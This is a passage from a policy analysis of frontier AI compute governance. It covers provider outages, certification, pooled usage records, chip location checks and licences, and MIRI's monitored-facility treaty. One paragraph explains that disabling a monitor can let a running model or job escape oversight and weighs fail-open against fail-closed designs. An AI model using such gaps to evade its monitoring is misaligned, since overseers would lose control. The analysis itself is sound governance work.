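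Physical damage could take much longer to repair than a software fault. Amazon warned of a prolonged recovery, and a developer that lost its chips would have to replace them during a shortage. In July, Epoch AI counted about 60 large AI sites, some still under construction, with an average of about 200,000 H100-equivalents each. A site of that size has less than half a percent of the world's compute, but more than a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

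Limiting frontier AI to a few companies doesn't necessarily put it in fewer buildings. Five companies could have sites on several continents, while 30 neoclouds could all rent space in Northern Virginia. A government worried about drone attacks should therefore check where the sites are before it considers how many companies own them. It should also make sure that a copy of each important model is stored at another location, even though extra copies increase the risk of theft.

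### What several providers add, and what a shared cause removes

A provider that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If it carries all the work, all of that work stops during those hours.

If the work is split equally among three providers that fail independently, and each is down 0.1% of the time, at least a third of the work is down for about 26 hours a year. That is three times as long as with a single provider. But all three are down together for only 0.001³ of the time, or about 0.03 seconds a year.

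Splitting the work among three providers doesn't change the average amount lost, because losing a third of the service for 26 hours wastes as much computing as losing all of it for 8.8 hours. To reduce that loss, each provider needs spare capacity for another's customers. If each of the three could carry half the work instead of a third, service would fall short only when two were down together, roughly a minute and a half a year. That takes 50% more chips, which for a developer of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025 would mean about 870,000 spare H100-equivalents, slightly more than CoreWeave owned.

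Without the spare capacity, backup can make an outage worse. When one of *n* equal providers fails and the rest take over its work, the fraction of their capacity in use rises from *u* to *u* × *n*/(*n* − 1). If three providers are running at 80% and one fails, the other two would be at 120% and could fail one after another, as Microsoft's servers did. With five providers at 80%, the remaining four would be at 100%. Adding providers therefore reduces the share of capacity each must keep idle to cover the loss of one.

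All of this assumes that the failures are independent. Let *p* be the fraction of time each provider is down, and let *c* be the share of that downtime with a cause that stops all three together, such as a flaw in software they all use. The three are then all down for approximately

*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)³

of the time. With *p* at 0.1% and *c* at one tenth, that is about 53 minutes a year, 100,000 times as long as with independent failures. The second term is so small that nearly all of the 53 minutes comes from the shared cause. If every failure has a shared cause, the result is 8.8 hours, the same as with a single provider.

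Customers able to switch between companies could have avoided much of the disruption from the large software failures at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026, because the failures happened on different days and had different immediate causes. Switching between regions of one company would have helped with the Sweden and London failures, but not with the Front Door failure. A flaw in Nvidia's chips or software could affect most providers at once, though no comparable failure has yet occurred.

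### What stops when a provider fails

The cost of an outage depends on what was running. A paused training run mostly costs money. At the 2026 rental price of roughly $21,000 a year per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 38,000 chips costs about $91,000 an hour, so an interruption as long as Amazon's would waste about $1.3 million. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they lose only the work done since the last copy. By comparison, Haranas quotes an estimate of $1.85 million an hour for a serious outage at an average business. That estimate comes from New Relic, which sells monitoring software and has some incentive to report a high number.

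A failed service can do harm that money doesn't repair. The London power cut affected hospitals, courts and several large banks, and the Associated Press's *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) noted that the effects could reach other countries whose apps relied on London. As hospitals and banks build AI models into urgent work, outages of those models will have the same effects.

An outage could also disable the systems that monitor AI. Microsoft's security product, Defender, was among the services that failed in November 2026, and a provider might use similar software to detect a stolen account or a forbidden training run. In both Amazon's 2025 failure and Google's, machines that were already running kept running while the systems that managed them failed. According to Amazon's report, servers that had lost contact with their management system had to reconnect before changes to customers'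 machines, such as shutdowns, could go through. A provider acting as enforcer could therefore be unable to stop a dangerous job that was still running.

Designers have to decide in advance whether a model keeps running when its monitor stops responding. Letting it run means that anyone who can disable the monitor can escape oversight, but shutting it down means that a fault in the monitor also disrupts any hospital that relies on the model. A reasonable compromise is to stop large training runs, where a delay does little harm, and let approved medical services continue for a limited time while staff watch them. An off switch that works without the normal control system would help in both cases.

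An AI service can fail while it is still running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes AI systems that keep answering on time while their answers get worse, perhaps because the supplier has changed the underlying model. A monitor that checks only whether the service responds would not detect this, and a guarantee of 99.9% availability does not limit how many answers can be wrong.

### How financial regulators treat critical suppliers

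Financial regulators have dealt with dependence on shared suppliers for longer than AI regulators have. Under British rules, a financial company must identify its important services, set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. The rules also cover AI systems that support those services. If a bank's limit for payments were two hours, the six-hour failure in London would have exceeded it unless the bank could switch to another system.

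But a bank can't repair Google's generators, and it may not know how many other banks rely on the same building. Britain and the European Union have therefore extended supervision to the suppliers. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators then set rules for designated companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, created similar oversight of critical technology suppliers.

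The EU's financial supervisors used this power in November 2025 to designate 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle but no company that mainly develops AI models. Britain has been slower, and in July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of major cloud and AI providers there as something commentators expected.

Both regimes let many companies share a few suppliers and put those suppliers under closer supervision, rather than trying to break up the market. They are useful models for a trusted-provider scheme because regulators assess whether customers could manage without a supplier as well as whether it behaves well. A provider that passes every security test and never misuses its position could still be a danger if nobody could replace it. However, the regimes' purpose is limited to finance. A hospital may benefit from improvements Google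 makes for banks, but neither regime sets a maximum interruption for hospitals or for the monitoring of frontier models.

### Do large providers fail less often?

Supporters of a short list can plausibly argue that large providers are more reliable than small ones, since the economies of scale that help them with security also apply to backup power and extra zones. But large providers also run more complicated control systems, which caused most of the failures described above.

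Lists of major outages don't show which providers fail most often. Haranas chose the biggest disruptions of the year, so companies with the most customers would dominate his list even if they rarely failed. Incident reports don't provide a failure rate either. Microsoft warns that its published times cover the whole incident and don't show what any particular customer experienced. A fair comparison would divide the customer-hours each provider lost by the customer-hours it sold, for neoclouds as well as hyperscalers. A regulator could require every approved provider to publish both numbers.

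Suppose the supporters are right, and a large provider is available 99.99% of the time while three small ones are each available 99.9% of the time. The large provider is down for about 53 minutes a year. A developer who wants the most computing for its money should choose it, because the small ones would lose ten times as much work. A hospital that needs at least some service at all times should prefer the three small ones if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of their downtime has a shared cause, all three will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, and the hospital will do no better than with the large provider.

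## Oversight with less concentration

The safety gains that supporters expect from trusted providers depend mostly on the rules those providers follow, and only partly on how few providers there are. A neocloud can also check who owns a customer, keep usage records and refuse blacklisted companies, as long as the law requires it and the neocloud can afford the staff. Applying the rules to more providers could therefore achieve much of the same safety while leaving customers more suppliers.

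### What really needs small numbers

A short list of providers makes it easier to catch customers who split their orders among several providers, but shared records would do the same. A short list can also reduce the number of places that hold a model's weights, but a law could do that directly by limiting each developer to storing its weights at two approved sites, whoever owns them. Refusing a customer is more effective when every provider capable of serving that customer obeys the rules, and a provider that could lose its licence over one customer has a strong reason to obey whether it has four competitors or 40.

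Close physical inspection is practical only if there are few sites, because inspectors can't be present at thousands of them. But it doesn't require that only a few companies own those sites.

### Open certification

Under open certification, any provider that meets a published security and reporting standard may hold frontier compute, wherever it is headquartered. The nearest legal precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule's "national validated end user" status. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries could apply for it. The status was only partly open, because an applicant's government also needed an arrangement with the US government.

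Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes security duties that tighten in steps. Companies would first tell the government how they protect training runs and weights. The government could later turn those protections into stricter written requirements, possibly modelled on RAND's five security levels. Certification would probably need tiers as well, because a company that rents out chips for medical imaging doesn't need the same defences as one that stores a frontier model. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* could be a starting point for the top tier's requirements.

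A certificate is less reliable when the provider chooses and pays the assessor, who then has a reason to be lenient. In a trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid these auditors from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A compute regulator could apply all three measures to the assessors who certify cloud providers.

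Providers might also seek certification from the most lenient country. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats such regulatory arbitrage as one reason for governments to act together. It finds strong benefits in internationalising the oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits in internationalising chip distribution.

### A shared record of usage

Ansari rates providers' billing records as ready to use in oversight now, but each provider's records cover only its own customers and omit the chips that companies run for themselves. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed, anonymised usage reports. A public body could also combine these reports.

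If a developer rents 8,000 H100s from each of five providers, it has 40,000 in total, more than the 38,000 that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Each provider would see only the 8,000 it rents out, but a body that combined their records using a shared customer code would see all 40,000.

The code has to hide the customer's name but still match across providers. An ordinary scrambling formula wouldn't hide it, because there are so few large customers that someone could run every likely name through the formula and compare the results. Adding a secret key prevents this if the providers share the key and the public body doesn't have it. The body could then see that one customer had crossed a threshold, but it would need a court order to make a provider reveal the name. Providers would still have to trace a given customer to the same beneficial owner, or the codes wouldn't match.

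Adding a register of chips would expose unreported use. Belfield proposes giving the most advanced chips unique identity numbers, recording them in a registry, and then documenting their chain of custody. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a global registry with checks on customers and, after sale, on the chips' location, as part of a system for pausing large training runs.

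With a registry, the public body could account for chip-hours the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A company with 20,000 registered chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it reports 9 million hours sold and 2 million idle or under repair, it has to explain the other 3.4 million. This method would also work for Google's and Meta's own projects, which have no outside customer to bill. A dishonest operator could exaggerate its idle time, so the body would still need to make surprise visits.

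A government could misuse the pooled records to find out where its opponents do their computing. Keeping the key separate from the records reduces that risk only while courts are independent.

### Checks built into chips

Location verification is the chip-based check closest to being used. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some way to detect diversion. The options include inspections, company statements, and a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

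The signal version relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and returns it. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can't be further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A chip moved from Johor in Malaysia to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't reply to a server in Johor in under 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so cheating would require extracting the key from the chip.

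The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request for comment. Its reported answer is still informative, because Nvidia had little reason to overstate how easily it could comply with a rule its association opposed.

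In November, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also rightly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, when only random or short-notice ones would stop an owner from preparing.

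Physical inspection needs no new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. But these methods do not show who is using a chip remotely.

Counting operations on the chip would help with that, but it is much less ready. One design that Ansari describes scatters 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Every block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence to continue. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design passes all the chip's data through a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

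Ansari cites an estimate that such features need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make the features harder to impose.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests installing verification devices first in the data centres that train the most powerful models. The devices could confirm how much computing a run used or whether it included certain types of data, but they would reveal nothing about a secret run in a building without them.

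Licences on chips could also concentrate power more than a short list of cloud companies would. Whoever signs the licences could stop a customer's machines in any country without a provider's cooperation. Requiring signatures from several independent bodies would make abuse harder, but the system would stop working if too many of them disagreed. Location checks carry less of this risk as long as a failed check leads to a visit rather than switching the chip off.

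### Duties to serve, explain and hear appeals

To limit providers' power, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for applying the law of railways, telephone networks and other utilities to AI. Its remedies include duties not to discriminate, separation of businesses and public alternatives.

A duty to serve would require an approved provider to offer similar customers similar terms. The US Communications Act of 1934 forbids telephone companies to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. Accelerators are scarcer than telephone lines, so a compute rule would also have to specify who waits for capacity, perhaps by reserving a tenth of new capacity for customers on short contracts. The duty would need exceptions so that providers could refuse dangerous customers. The law could list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a failed identity check or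 a documented breach, and prohibit refusals based on commercial rivalry.

Providers should also have to explain a refusal. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes hosting companies give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. It requires only online platforms to run a complaints system. Neither requirement would help a customer whose service ends because of sanctions.

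Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The communities that lasted tended to use penalties that grew with the offence and to give members quick, inexpensive ways to settle disputes. A cloud provider might similarly warn a customer first, then limit its chips, and close the account only for a serious or repeated breach. The comparison is imperfect because Ostrom's communities helped to write their own rules, whereas a start-up has no vote on the rules Amazon sets for its customers.

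If customers can appeal before being cut off, a dangerous one could keep computing during the appeal. A customer on course to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would complete another 11% of the run during a ten-day appeal. Pausing the run and saving the model would prevent that. For a cluster of 38,000 chips, a ten-day pause costs about $22 million at 2026 rental prices, which a public fund could repay to customers who win. Pausing is a sensible default for training, but a service that hospitals rely on should normally keep running until the appeal ends.

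### Separation and switching

Separating cloud businesses from AI laboratories would remove the conflict of interest a company has when it checks itself or a competitor. In 1906 the US Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they produced, since a railway with its own coal mines could treat rival mines unfairly. Three years later the Supreme Court read the law as allowing a railway to carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. A rule for AI would need to address the same loophole, because Microsoft and Amazon own shares in laboratories they supply.

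Such a rule would affect fewer chips than its supporters might hope. Google would have to sell either its cloud business or DeepMind, which used about a quarter of the compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Meta has no cloud business to sell, so its laboratory would still control its own machines. Separation would also end benefits such as the close cooperation between the people who design Google's chips and those who train its models. Having an outside body do the checks would solve much of the problem with fewer drawbacks, though it wouldn't stop Google from favouring DeepMind when chips are scarce.

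The EU's Data Act will make it easier to switch cloud providers by banning switching charges from 12 January 2027. These charges hardly matter to the largest AI developers. At five cents a gigabyte, moving ten petabytes of data costs $500,000, or 0.05% of a $1 billion annual cloud bill. These developers would benefit more from limits on minimum-spend contracts and from software that runs on several makes of chip.

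Switching can also let a customer escape a justified refusal. Providers could prevent this by sharing their refusals, but one provider's mistake would then affect the customer at all of them. Sharing refusals is therefore defensible only if the customer can appeal.

### Publicly owned compute

Governments can also own accelerators. Garrido-Merchán cites the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the EU's EuroHPC programme, which pool publicly funded computing for researchers. The BigScience project used publicly granted supercomputers to produce an openly licensed language model.

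Matching a frontier developer would cost far more. At $30,000 a chip, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $52 billion, before buildings and electricity. At the same price, 20,000 chips for a public facility would cost $600 million. The facility could serve safety researchers or start-ups that private providers consider too small. Those customers would gain another supplier, but the state could also deny them access, so a panel independent of ministers should decide who gets time on the chips.

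### A few internationally monitored facilities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, wants to gather chips together. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to be led by the US and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

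Under the treaty, any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at peak 8-bit speed would take a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit protects the ban on larger runs fairly well. But they could pass 10²², where monitoring begins, in under four days, so the treaty would depend on owners to report the smallest monitored runs themselves.

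The proposed treaty requires much less trust in private companies. If Amazon were a trusted provider, its staff would decide whether a customer's work looks suspicious. Under the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve each monitored run, and an international technical body could pause it, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A facility would have to close if the inspectors couldn't verify what its chips were doing. The treaty also aims to stop frontier training, which trusted providers would host.

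The *Summary* says that facilities must be "few enough" to monitor. If every site were as large as the average of the 60 or so biggest in July 2026, about 220 would hold all the world's compute. Employing ten inspectors at each seems affordable, since the total of 2,200 would be slightly smaller than the entire staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, points out that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are, so finding them should be easy.

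Trusting the hardware would be harder, because each country would worry that a chipmaker had hidden a weakness in the machines used for checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a data centre both sides trust could take years of joint work. Scher and colleagues plan to begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and to develop tamper-resistant devices later.

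The treaty would move power from companies to two governments. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the US and China and decide by unanimous consent, so other signatories would follow rules they had no vote on. As the *Summary* describes it, the council would also approve surprise inspections, which seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to investigate with its own intelligence agencies.

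Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist. MIRI argues that a coalition could deter other countries from racing ahead, even without worldwide membership, if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That argument is strongest while the coalition includes both the US and China.

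### The designs compared

The ratings in the table are judgements about how each design would change the situation in late 2026. The table includes the closed list for comparison.

| Design | Customer checks | Weight security | Enforceable refusal | Resistance to abuse | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of five providers | Better, except for in-house work | Better only if all five are secure | Stronger | Worse | Worse |
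| Open certification | Better | Better if audits are strict | Stronger, since breaches cost the certificate | Slightly better | Little change |
| Pooled records | Much better for split orders | No change | Slightly stronger | Depends on who can identify customers | No change |
| Location checks | No help with remote users | No change | Stronger against smuggling | Little change | Little change |
| Licences on chips | Better at measuring use, but not before the 2030s | No change | Very strong | Much worse with a single signer | Worse |
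| Service and appeal duties | No change | No change | Slower | Better | Slightly better |
| Separation of clouds and laboratories | More impartial | No change | Stronger for in-house work | Better | No change |
| Easier switching | Slightly harder | Slightly worse if copies multiply | Weaker | Better | Better |
| Public compute | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator | Slightly weaker | Mixed | Slightly better |
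| Monitored facilities | Inspectors check the work itself | Better if the sites are well guarded | Very strong | Depends on two governments | Worse |

No design does well on all five tests, and the two with the strongest refusals leave the most power with whoever controls them. Combinations do better because pooled records make up for the main weakness of using many certified providers, and a duty to hear appeals limits the harm when a certifier or provider makes a mistake. Easier switching and shared refusals conflict, so a government that wants both has to decide which customers it is more worried about.

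### A Malaysian provider under two designs

A mid-sized company headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, with no Chinese owners and good physical security, might want to put 20,000 H100-class chips in a data centre in Johor. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that a Saudi company's purchase of 18,000 newer Nvidia chips would allow significant commercial AI work without threatening the American lead. But the Malaysian company's chips could match GPT-4's training compute in about 34 days at 34% utilisation, so the cluster is large enough to deserve oversight.

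The exemption in the November 2026 rule depends on nationality, so the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence, however good the company's guards are, while an American competitor's supplier doesn't. Neither company could rent more than about 4% of that many chips to Chinese customers without a licence. The Malaysian company could sell itself to an American parent or lease its building to an American cloud company, but either choice would leave the market with one fewer independent provider.

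It would also face risks that it can't control. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing, so a careful company's prospects could suffer because others in its country were careless. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but investors and lenders began reassessing the risks after the rule appeared (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The trade minister told operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), but his government was still asking Washington how the licences would work and what services operators could provide to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

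Under open certification, the company would apply to a certifier, which would assign an assessor to inspect its buildings, staff and network. If the company passed, it would register every chip, accept location checks and surprise visits, and send monthly usage records to the pool. If it failed, it would learn why and could reapply after fixing the problem. The US government would have to accept the certificate in place of a licence.

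The company could take this route only if it could afford to qualify. It could earn about $420 million a year by renting out all its chips at the 2026 price of roughly $21,000 per chip per year. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 5% of that, which the company could probably afford. A security programme costing $100 million would take 24% and might put it out of business. If the requirements were tiered, the company could qualify to run ordinary training and inference at the lower cost and leave the storage of frontier weights to others.

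Hidden customers would remain a problem. In *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL. A certificate would have to require the operator to name the final user, and the assessor would have to check contracts and payments, though a well-built shell company could still deceive both the operator and the assessor.

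American prosecutors would also have less power over a Malaysian company than over an American one. The certifier could ask for a deposit that the company would forfeit if it diverted chips. If diversion would earn the company *G* and inspectors would catch it with probability *p*, the deposit would have to exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p* to make diversion unprofitable. Suppose the company could resell each chip at a profit of $20,000, for a total of $400 million. With a detection rate of 25%, which is Epoch AI's middle guess for chip smuggling, the deposit would have to exceed $1.2 billion, twice the price of the chips. If location checks raised the rate to 90%, about $45 million would be enough.
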